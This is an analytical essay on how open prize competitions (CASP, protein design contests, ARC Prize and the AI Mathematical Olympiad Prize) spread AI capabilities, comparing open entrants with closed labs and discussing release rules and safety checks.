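CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a shared task in biology that pays no prize money. It has given entrants a new set of secret questions every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. CASP teams try to calculate the shape from the order.

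DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won the 2018 and 2020 contests with successive versions of a program called AlphaFold. Both times, academics had a similar system running before DeepMind released any code.

### Questions with no known answer

In the early 1990s several groups announced great progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of these groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. CASP's founders therefore asked laboratories for proteins whose structures were about to be solved, and gave entrants only the sequences.

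CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, still tests teams on structures that have not been made public. In its latest round, CASP (2026) released sequences from late April to the end of July. The laboratories that supplied the proteins had to keep their results out of papers, preprints and databases until the modelling ended, according to CASP's call for proteins. Teams typically get three weeks to predict each structure. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. The assessors know the teams only by number, and they cannot compete in the category they judge.

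The main score is GDT-TS, which runs from 0 to 100:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A computer lays the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible. P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is the average of the four, so percentages of 45, 65, 80 and 90 give a score of 70. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, describe a score of about 20 as largely random and 50 as the right overall shape. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

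CASP also requires every team to describe its method in an abstract. Otherwise, the assessors will not recognise the team's results and it cannot speak at the conference. Entrants agree that this final disclosure will give enough detail for others to learn from, but they need not publish code. Some predicted structures also circulate during the contest, because certain entrants run public prediction websites. For one protein in 2020, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted the structure that Tencent's website had produced, a few of them with minor changes.

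### AlphaFold and trRosetta

By 2018 the leading teams all compared the slightly different versions of a protein found in related species to help predict its shape. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The first AlphaFold used a neural network to turn these patterns into likely distances between amino acids, then adjusted the chain until it fitted those distances as well as possible.

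At CASP13, in December 2018, AlphaFold's median score was 68.5. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports a median of 58.9 for the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, compared with about 40 for the best entrant two years earlier. But AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins, and a rival, RaptorX, also predicted distances between amino acids.

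The first independent system to overtake AlphaFold was trRosetta. *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted inter-residue orientations* (Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2019), which described the system, was posted on 18 November 2019, about 350 days after the conference. The team had DeepMind's abstract and talk to work from, as well as an article about DeepMind's entry that the contest's journal had published that autumn. They followed AlphaFold's method of folding the chain and added a network that predicted the angles between amino acids as well as the distances.

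Yang and colleagues tested trRosetta on 31 of the hardest CASP13 proteins, using a different measure that runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.625, compared with 0.587 for AlphaFold. A basic version that predicted only distances scored 0.537, so imitation alone would not have matched AlphaFold. Better training and choice of data raised the score to 0.592, and predicting angles as well raised it to 0.625. The comparison slightly favors trRosetta, because its network had access to protein sequences collected too late for CASP13. But it also needed less computing to train than AlphaFold, according to Du (2021), and its creators published their code immediately. DeepMind's main paper, by Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, was published 73 days after trRosetta's preprint, with only part of the code.

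### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. Even on the hardest proteins, it usually scored above 80, while the next best models scored below 60. The assessors, who did not yet know who had submitted the predictions, wondered whether the group was cheating. As a check, Lupas's laboratory entered a membrane protein whose structure it had spent almost ten years trying to determine from X-ray data. No one knew the structure, so no one could have leaked it. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, the laboratory solved the structure easily.

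CASP announced the results on 30 November 2020, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. DeepMind's John Jumper outlined the system, AlphaFold 2, in a conference talk. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) took five ideas from that talk in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. First, AlphaFold 2 read the sequences of related proteins directly, rather than a statistical summary of them. Second, it used attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network relate distant parts of a chain. Third, it passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances. Fourth, it moved the atoms directly in three dimensions. Fifth, DeepMind trained all the parts together to improve the final shape.

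The talk did not explain how to fit these parts together. Baek and colleagues, whose team included members of David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, tried many arrangements. They settled on one that AlphaFold 2 did not use, in which the network worked on sequences, distances and three-dimensional positions at once. From 15 May 2021, 166 days after the CASP14 announcement, their system RoseTTAFold ran in CAMEO, a continuous blind test of prediction websites. Over the next five weeks it beat every other site on 69 medium and hard proteins.

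RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins. Baek and colleagues suggest that their smaller computers may have limited its accuracy. But it needed far less computing power to run. DeepMind reported using several graphics processors for days on a single prediction, while one version of RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one processor, after a 90-minute database search.

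DeepMind published its full method and code on 15 July 2021, 227 days after the announcement and on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a commentary by an Oxford researcher, welcomed the more than 70 pages of answers and several thousand lines of code. DeepMind had submitted its paper to *Nature* in May, before the RoseTTAFold team posted a preprint, so RoseTTAFold did not prompt the paper, though it may have affected how soon DeepMind released the code.

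The code let many more people use the method. DeepMind did not enter the next CASP, in 2022, but other teams used its programs, including a version for complexes (groups of proteins that bind together). Predictions for complexes became far more accurate, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvement directly to AlphaFold methods. By 2024 the large majority of CASP entrants were using some version of AlphaFold.

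### What the demonstrations contributed

The CASP14 scores and the outline of the method came out within days of each other, so nobody can tell how much progress Baker's laboratory would have made from the scores alone. Before the conference, a research group would have had little reason to spend months trying out arrangements of attention networks. Afterwards, it knew that a solution existed and which components to try. Baek and colleagues also say that the result had left researchers wondering whether anyone outside a leading AI company could match it, and RoseTTAFold then showed that a university could come close.

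The researchers best placed to respond to AlphaFold 2 were already among the leaders in the field. Members of Baker's laboratory worked on both trRosetta, the next best method after AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, and RoseTTAFold. On Kaggle, too, a sudden jump in the top score spurred on the strongest teams and discouraged others. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who attended the conference, said he was in shock and many others were in denial, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024).

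AlQuraishi also made the best estimates of how the field would have done without DeepMind. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he calculated that the second-best team in 2018 had improved by about as much as the field normally did between contests, and that AlphaFold was ahead of that team by the same amount again, a lead of roughly two years. Yang and colleagues closed that gap in one year, which suggests that seeing AlphaFold sped them up, although the whole field was also speeding up. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi judged that AlphaFold2, unlike the first AlphaFold, went beyond normal academic progress. Academics already had some of the ideas, including AlQuraishi's own proposal to train the whole network together, but they would probably have needed several more years to put everything together.

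It is harder to say what would have happened without CASP. Bouatta and colleagues think protein structure suited DeepMind because it offered a vast number of possibilities to search, a clear measure of success and plenty of data. CASP provided only the measure, and DeepMind could have tested itself on newly published structures instead. But biologists had heard exaggerated claims before, and CASP's blind test persuaded them within days. Without that test, rivals would have been unlikely to spend months reproducing a result they doubted.

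### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The system predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind released no code, but offered a website that limited daily predictions, banned commercial use and allowed only a short list of small molecules. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to develop drugs.

More than a thousand scientists signed a letter complaining that nobody could check the results or build on them and that *Nature* had not enforced its own policy on code. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use, and it did so on 11 November. Academics could then apply for the trained weights, which Google granted at its discretion, but companies could not use them.

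By then others had built their own versions. Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, reporting accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed on 17 November with Boltz-1, which anyone could use commercially. OpenFold3, another open version, came out in October 2025 (Voss, 2026, *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*).

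| | AlphaFold | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shown | December 2018 | 30 November 2020 | 8 May 2024 |
| Independent system | trRosetta, 18 November 2019 | RoseTTAFold, 15 May 2021 | Chai-1, 9 September 2024 |
| Lag | about 350 days | 166 days | 124 days |
| What the copiers had | Talk, abstract, later an article | Talk and abstract | Full paper with step-by-step algorithms |
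| How close they came | Ahead | Behind | About level |
| DeepMind's code | January 2020, in part | 15 July 2021 | 11 November 2024, restricted |

Withholding AlphaFold 3's code did not stop well-funded groups from building similar systems within months. These groups had a detailed paper, three years' experience with AlphaFold 2's public code, and investors willing to pay for the computing. RoseTTAFold's creators had only an outline of AlphaFold 2, and they did not match its accuracy. The shorter lag for AlphaFold 3 is therefore not evidence that secrecy had become less effective. Withholding the description as well as the code probably reduced rivals' accuracy more than withholding the code alone.

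The 2024 CASP offers another test of this, since AlphaFold 3 appeared while the contest was running. Entrants could use DeepMind's website for proteins, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that many did so effectively. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the top groups significantly outperformed AlphaFold's default predictions for complexes. The website did not accept most drug-like molecules, so it was little help with them. When the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 on the contest's drug-like molecules for comparison, it comfortably beat every entrant. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with the idea that people can soon improve on a system's results if they can use it, even without its code, and fall behind for a while if they can't.

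The restrictions lasted longest for drug companies and for small laboratories that could not train a copy themselves. They now have plenty of options. Tamarind Bio, which runs such models for paying customers, offers Chai-1 and Boltz-1's successor as reproductions of AlphaFold 3 on its *Structure Prediction* page. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported on ESMFold2, a newer model whose creators had used it to build an open atlas of predicted structures.

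### CASP17

Single proteins have become so easy to predict that they no longer separate the best teams. For the 2026 round, CASP therefore told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a structure AlphaFold 3 can predict well is probably not hard enough. The organisers asked for RNA, very large proteins, antibodies attached to their targets, and proteins from viruses and parasites. They also arranged for entrants to receive large batches of AlphaFold-based models of protein complexes, so that teams without powerful computers could start from the same models as everyone else.

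The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for immune complexes and single proteins, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report by China's state news agency based on information from the winners' own centre. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the most promising structure, whereas AlphaFold 2 had won with one new program.

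CASP has also come to depend partly on money from Google DeepMind, its most famous entrant. In 2025 the company gave CASP a one-time gift to cover about 12 months, according to a STAT news report quoted by boboviz (2025) on a volunteer computing forum.

General-purpose AI can now do some protein structure prediction too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that leading coding agents predict structures reasonably well if they can search databases of known proteins. Without the databases, their accuracy drops sharply, and they are barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts.

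### From prediction to design

Protein designers work on the reverse problem, finding a sequence for a protein that will do a certain job. They can use prediction programs to discard sequences whose predicted structures differ from the intended one. Baker's laboratory also turned RoseTTAFold into RFdiffusion, which generates new protein shapes. The systems built to match AlphaFold therefore also spread the ability to design proteins.

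Protein design contests need a laboratory to make and test the entries. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company, ran two rounds in 2024 for proteins that attach to EGFR, a molecule involved in many cancers. About 2.5 per cent of the designs it tested in the first round attached, and about 13 per cent in the second. Adaptyv had published the first round's results before the second, so entrants could learn from the failures. But many of the later designs adapted known antibodies, which explains some of the improvement. For a further contest in late 2025, Adaptyv chose a surface protein of the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. The Align Foundation, a non-profit, chose enzymes that break down plastic for its 2025 tournament.

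A protein that attaches to a virus may help block or detect it, so these contests mostly reward defensive work. Biosecurity experts worry about other uses of the same tools, such as designing new toxins or altering a virus so that it spreads more easily or escapes immunity. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, concluded that existing tools could help design simple molecules such as toxins but not an entirely new virus. Later that year, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI to write genomes for working viruses that infect only bacteria.

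There is a good case that structure prediction itself adds little to these dangers. A program like AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein whose sequence the user already has. It does not show whether the protein would harm anyone, nor does it help anyone make or deliver it. Laboratories had already published the structures of many well-known toxins. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts on the risks and benefits before it released AlphaFold 3. The main objection is that prediction programs are now parts of design programs, so an argument about prediction alone covers less and less of how people use these tools.

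Developers have been more cautious with models that generate sequences. EvolutionaryScale removed viruses and certain toxins from the training data of its open model ESM3 in 2024. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for Evo 2. These gaps make the models less useful for vaccine work, and someone with the skill and the missing data can restore some of the lost ability with further training. CASP, whose published rules contain no safety criterion, has instead asked for more viral proteins, because current programs sometimes do badly on them and better predictions would help medical research.

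Many researchers would rather put the safeguard where a design becomes a physical substance. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders, and in March 2024 more than 90 protein scientists pledged to buy only from companies that do. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could rewrite known toxins so that the screening software missed some of them. They used staged disclosure, telling the suppliers first, helping to repair the software, and limiting access to the most sensitive data. The repaired software caught most but not all of the rewritten toxins, so the flaw was only partly patchable in Shevlane and Dafoe's sense.

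A design contest can build in the same check more easily than CASP. CASP handles only computer models, which entrants can produce and keep without the organisers' help. A company like Adaptyv has to make every protein it tests, so it can refuse a dangerous design before anyone produces it. The company still has to decide whether to publish the sequence.

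## ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

CASP lets entrants keep their code private if they describe their methods, but ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize pay only teams that also publish their code. Companies with closed models worked on similar problems in the same years and published little more than their scores, so we can use these prizes to compare compulsory openness with secrecy.

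ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that most people find easy and computers have found hard. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set in 2019, along with a definition of general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The format, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe, uses grids of coloured squares, with the numbers 0 to 9 standing for the colours. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This invented example is smaller than most:

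```
First pair            Second pair           Test
0 3 0     0 0 0       2 0 0     0 0 0       4 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 7  →  0 0 7       0 8 0  →  ? ? ?
5 0 0     5 3 0       0 0 7     2 0 7       4 0 0     ? ? ?
```

In the first pair, the coloured squares seem to fall to the bottom of the grid, but the pair also fits a rule that writes each column's colour in the bottom row and clears everything else. The second pair rules this out because both 7s remain. The squares must fall and pile up, so the answer has 4 8 0 in the bottom row, 4 0 0 in the middle row, and an empty top row.

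A solver gets two attempts at each test grid. The puzzles require no language or knowledge of the world, only ideas that children grasp by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising old ones should not help. When the organisers tested their second set, ARC-AGI-2, on members of the public, at least two people solved each puzzle without training.

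### Publish first, then see the score

The ARC Prize began in June 2024 and runs on Kaggle. Its organiser, a non-profit also called ARC Prize, says its main mission is to "accelerate progress toward open Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

Entrants must put all the code and methods they wrote themselves into the public domain, under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose without crediting the author. Any code they borrowed must at least have an open-source licence. Under the 2026 rules, teams must publish before they receive their official score on the private puzzles, so a team can't learn that it has won and then turn down the prize to keep its method private.

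Kaggle's computers have no internet connection during scoring, so an entry cannot send the puzzles to GPT or Claude. It has to run on models the team can copy onto Kaggle's machines, which in practice means open-weight models. The computing budget is also limited to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page.

### Three years of results

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
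|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 (over two contests) |
| First prize winner's score | 53.5% | 24.03% | 91.25% |
| Papers submitted | 47 | 90 | 708 |

The best score rose from 33 per cent before the 2024 contest to 55.5 per cent, but MindsAI, the team that achieved it, did not win because it chose not to publish its code. The first prize of $25,000 went instead to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5 per cent (ARC Prize, 2024). The organisers knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their plans to work on the puzzles. A company that hopes to sell its method is unlikely to give it away for $25,000, and the organisers admitted that the prize's incentives did not really suit such teams.

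MindsAI's secrecy probably kept little from its rivals. The team published an entry in 2025 that took third prize. It relied on test-time training, a technique the ARChitects and an academic group had already described in 2024. A program using this technique briefly trains its model on a puzzle's example pairs before answering. Two or three pairs are too few to learn from, so the program makes more by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. If it turns the falling-squares puzzle on its side, the squares slide left instead of down, which gives the model another example of the same idea.

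The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the lower scores do not mean that the programs had got worse. The team NVARC won with 24.03 per cent, at a computing cost of 20 cents a puzzle (ARC Prize (2025)). A separate list of that year's high scores on ARC Prize's site puts the company Giotto.ai first with 27.08 per cent, but it is not among the winners, and the results announcement gives no reason. The list may come from different puzzles, since several other teams' scores on it are also higher than their final scores.

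For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set a target of 85 per cent and promised the grand prize to the top scorer, because this was the last year the contest would use these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent and won the first grand prize the contest has awarded, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Chen's winnings, including a paper award, came to about $450,000.

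The team count for 2026 includes a second contest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come with no instructions, so it overstates growth on the original puzzles. The number of papers still rose almost eightfold in a year. (Faisal dates the earlier total of 90 papers to 2024, but ARC Prize's own count for that year was 47.)

### What later entrants reused

NVARC's 2025 program combined two published methods. Its main part was an improved version of the ARChitects' winning 2024 entry, which the team trained on many puzzles it had generated by computer. The team added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network with only 7 million parameters that drafts an answer and then corrects it up to 16 times. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had published that model in early October 2025, about four weeks before the contest closed. Another entrant also adapted it in time to submit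 a paper. This was one of the shortest lags between publication and reuse in any of these contests, and it was possible because the code was public and the model was small enough to train cheaply.

In 2026, Nicky Case and Nora Danger reused NVARC's program alongside their own, AlexNot, which contains no neural network and searches for short sets of instructions that reproduce the examples. On its own, AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. It finished quickly enough on Kaggle's machines to leave plenty of time to run NVARC's program as well. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the two programs together scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is about seven points above NVARC's winning score, although the two figures may come from different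 puzzles. Two people with an unusual idea could therefore start from the previous year's best program instead of spending months building an equivalent.

In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, sharing began before the deadline. ARC Prize (2026) paid $37,500 to the three best open entries as of 30 June, published them, and told everyone else that the fastest way to start was to copy one. The second and third entries were themselves adapted from a template that the organisers supplied, with Google's open-weight model Gemma in place of OpenAI's. The leading entry, from the research group Tufa Labs, uses Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to write and run small pieces of Python code as it plays.

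This is close to the mixed rule in Boudreau and Lakhani's programming experiment. Tufa Labs published its code four months before the deadline and still won, with a final score of 72.56 per cent. Early disclosure could still weaken incentives for other teams, since a team with only one good idea risks more from imitators than a team that expects to keep improving.

Reuse outside the contest is harder to trace. The best-documented example is Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that keeps its whole history in a separate log and looks up only the parts it needs. The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award used a very similar method, but the toolkit's developers credit the idea to published research called PRO-LONG, which they could have found without a prize.

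ARC Prize also claims some credit for a wider shift in AI during 2024, away from simply training larger language models. It cites DeepMind's AlphaProof, from July of that year, and OpenAI's o1, from September. Both came out within about three months of the contest's launch, so work on them must have begun before it, and the prize can't have influenced either one much.

### Closed models got there first

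In December 2024, the ARChitects received their prize for a score of 53.5 per cent. That same month, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on similar puzzles. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 per cent, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI did not publish the model or explain in detail how it worked.

However, OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public puzzles, and other companies probably did something similar. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the test had shown the model only the numbers. Entrants had to share their work openly and the companies did not, so knowledge flowed much more freely from the contest to the closed laboratories than in the other direction.

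Open programs were much cheaper to run than commercial models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score of any commercial model that ARC Prize had checked, 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. NVARC scored 24.03 per cent at a tenth of that cost. A start-up called Poetiq scored 54 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a puzzle, by having the model repeatedly write a solution, test it on the example pairs and revise it. Poetiq published the software for this loop, but users still had to pay Google for the model. Poetiq later scored 75 per cent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at less than $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

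By the time the next contest closed eleven months later, Chen's offline program had passed all of those scores. ARC Prize had promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to keep the competition going until an efficient open program reached 85 per cent. One did so almost two years after o3's result, on a harder set of puzzles.

On the ARC-AGI-3 games the gap between open and closed entries looks much smaller. The best closed models could barely play them in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and Tufa Labs had beaten that score by the contest's deadline 60 days later. But Tufa Labs wrote its software specifically for these games, while Astra was tested with a deliberately plain setup that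 the organisers apply to every company's model. With a setup closer to the one OpenAI uses in its own products, Astra had already scored 99.9 per cent. Open entries therefore trail closed ones by two months or by much longer, depending on which of Astra's scores one accepts.

### 70.3 per cent or 100 per cent

The software around a model, called a harness, passes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves, and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize's original harness for the games discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record. A model that worked out on its third move that a red key opens a red door would have only a short note about it by the fourth.

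OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to this in July. OpenAI reran its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings it also uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

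ARC Prize used a plain harness because, if every company brings its own software, nobody can tell whether a high score comes from the model or from engineers who have studied the test. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as the company states the settings and the cost. That seems right, since customers will use the model with those settings.

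ARC Prize now publishes scores both under its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, and with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives 62.7 per cent for $26,098 under the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for $18,817 with the adapter. By December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 and 100 per cent respectively. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2 per cent.

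Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the private games. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. She also noted that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none.

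Her headline goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory support in July and scored only 38.3 per cent, on public games that were easier for it than the private ones. Most of the difference between 38.3 and 99.9 per cent must therefore come from the model. The harness makes a large difference, but only when the model can use the information kept in memory.

The dispute also affected how techniques spread. In its article, OpenAI told everyone, including rivals, that memory was holding models back and which settings would help. Open entrants learned what OpenAI's adapter does, and several built a memory of their own. But they cannot inspect Astra's reasoning, which the adapter stores, because OpenAI keeps it in a form that outsiders can't read.

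### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, set up the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize in November 2023 with $10 million. Half is for the first publicly shared model to perform at gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The rest pays for progress prizes on Kaggle.

Students at the Olympiad write proofs, which human markers grade. The progress prizes use new problems with whole-number answers, so that a computer can score thousands of entries. A program can therefore win with correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which would earn a student few marks.

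The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize has rules similar to ARC Prize's. Entries must use openly available models and run without internet access, and winners must publish their work to collect the money. In the first round, entrants could use only models released before 23 February 2024, so a better model released halfway through could not decide the result. The first two rounds also offered a smaller award for sharing a strong program early.

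| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to June 2024 | October 2024 to April 2025 |
| Winner | Numina | NemoSkills, a team from NVIDIA |
| Problems solved | 29 out of 50 | 34 out of 50 |
| First prize | $131,072 | $262,144 |

The second round's problems were considerably harder, so the rise from 29 to 34 understates the improvement. A third round opened in November 2025, but outsiders have had longer to build on the first two.

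Numina, a non-profit that worked with the AI company Hugging Face, started from a small open model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It trained the model in two stages, first to write out solutions in words and then to mix words with short Python programs. For each contest problem, the model wrote dozens of solutions, and the program ran their code and submitted the most common answer. For example, if 19 of 48 attempts give the answer 52 and no other answer appears more than six times, the program submits 52. This voting works because wrong attempts tend to reach different answers.

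### Training data as a prize winner's legacy

Numina published its training data as well as its model. The main collection, NuminaMath, contains about 860,000 problems with worked solutions, from school exercises to Olympiad questions. Numina used GPT-4, a closed model, to tidy up solutions and to write many of the ones that include code.

Developers' descriptions of their training data show that at least eight other models had used NuminaMath by February 2025, about seven months after its release. They are SmolLM2 and OpenR1-Qwen-7B from Hugging Face, Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Sky-T1 from Berkeley, s1 from Stanford, Eurus-2, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThinker. The true number must be higher, because many developers do not list their data, and models that learned from these eight inherited some of NuminaMath's effect.

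At least five of the eight kept Numina's problems but replaced its solutions with better ones from newer models. The winning program was out of date within a year, but the large collection of problems stayed useful because each new generation of models could write new solutions and check them against the known answers. A study of how far a contest spreads a capability should therefore cover the winners' data as well as their code.

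NVIDIA did the same in April 2025, the month the second round ended, when it released OpenMathReasoning, a dataset with 3.2 million long written solutions and 1.7 million that use code. Two open models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, generated much of it. NVIDIA also released four models trained on the data, the smallest of which can run on an ordinary desktop computer.

Ivan Sorokin, a member of NVIDIA's winning team, then helped to win ARC Prize 2025 as part of NVARC, which also relied on a large amount of computer-generated training data. As in the driverless car races, the technique spread through someone who had already used it. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to share its data, because it sells the chips that other people need to train on that data, much as Velodyne sold laser scanners to the teams it raced against.

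Numina would probably have released some of this without the prize, since its purpose was to publish mathematical data. NVIDIA had also published earlier collections. The prize set a deadline for both and gave everyone else a reason to believe that the data worked.

### The gap in mathematics

Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard on the Olympiad's problems in July 2024, a few weeks after Numina's program solved 29 much easier problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard with closed systems, each solving five of the six problems.

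On 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeekMath-V2 became the first open-weight model reported to have achieved the same result on those problems. DeepSeek developed it outside the contest, so the prize deserves little direct credit for closing the gap.

Prize entries were further behind, partly because of the rules. In the second round, a program had about six minutes per problem on modest hardware. An unreleased version of o3, which OpenAI let the organisers test with far more computing, solved more than 40 of 50 problems from that round. A contest with a tight budget measures what people can do cheaply, so its lag behind the best closed system will always look longer than the lag in open models generally. It is still useful for measuring when a capability reaches people with little money.

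### The case for compulsory release, and the missing safety check

Without compulsory release, ARC Prize's 2024 money would have gone to MindsAI, and the public would have learned only that a score of 55.5 per cent was possible. Because of the rule, the money went instead to a program that NVARC could build on, and NVARC's program then helped Case and Danger. Publication also lets other people check that a score is genuine, and it gives researchers without a large budget something to work with when the best closed models cost thousands of dollars to test.

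One objection to both prizes is that neither has made safety a condition of payment. ARC Prize's general rules for 2026 cover licences, reproducibility and internet access, but contain no safety criterion. They list "accelerate the discovery of AGI" among the competition's goals. The mathematics prize's main conditions also omit safety and concern which models entrants may use and what winners must publish.

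ARC Prize makes this more serious because teams publish their programs before they get official scores, so nobody has measured how capable a program is when it becomes public. Staged disclosure works in the opposite order. The licence does not help either, because it allows every use, and nobody can recall code that people have already copied.

So far the added risk looks small. A program that solves coloured puzzles for 20 cents each does not help anyone build a weapon, and people who want a general assistant can pay for a far more capable closed model. Most prize entries would easily pass the marginal risk test that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed. The mathematics data raise slightly more doubt, since developers used them to improve general reasoning models, but the strongest models in that area also came from companies that were not competing.

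This defence assumes that the winning methods are narrow, but ARC Prize's case for its own importance assumes that they are general. The organisation argues that repeated revision works in any field where a computer can check the result and the model knows enough about the subject. Breaking into software is such a field, because an attack either works or fails. Faisal reports that the organisers also believe the skills ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration, underlie the recent AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations. If they are right, a method that wins at puzzles could be useful for many other tasks, including attacks, and the fact that these are only puzzles is much less reassuring.

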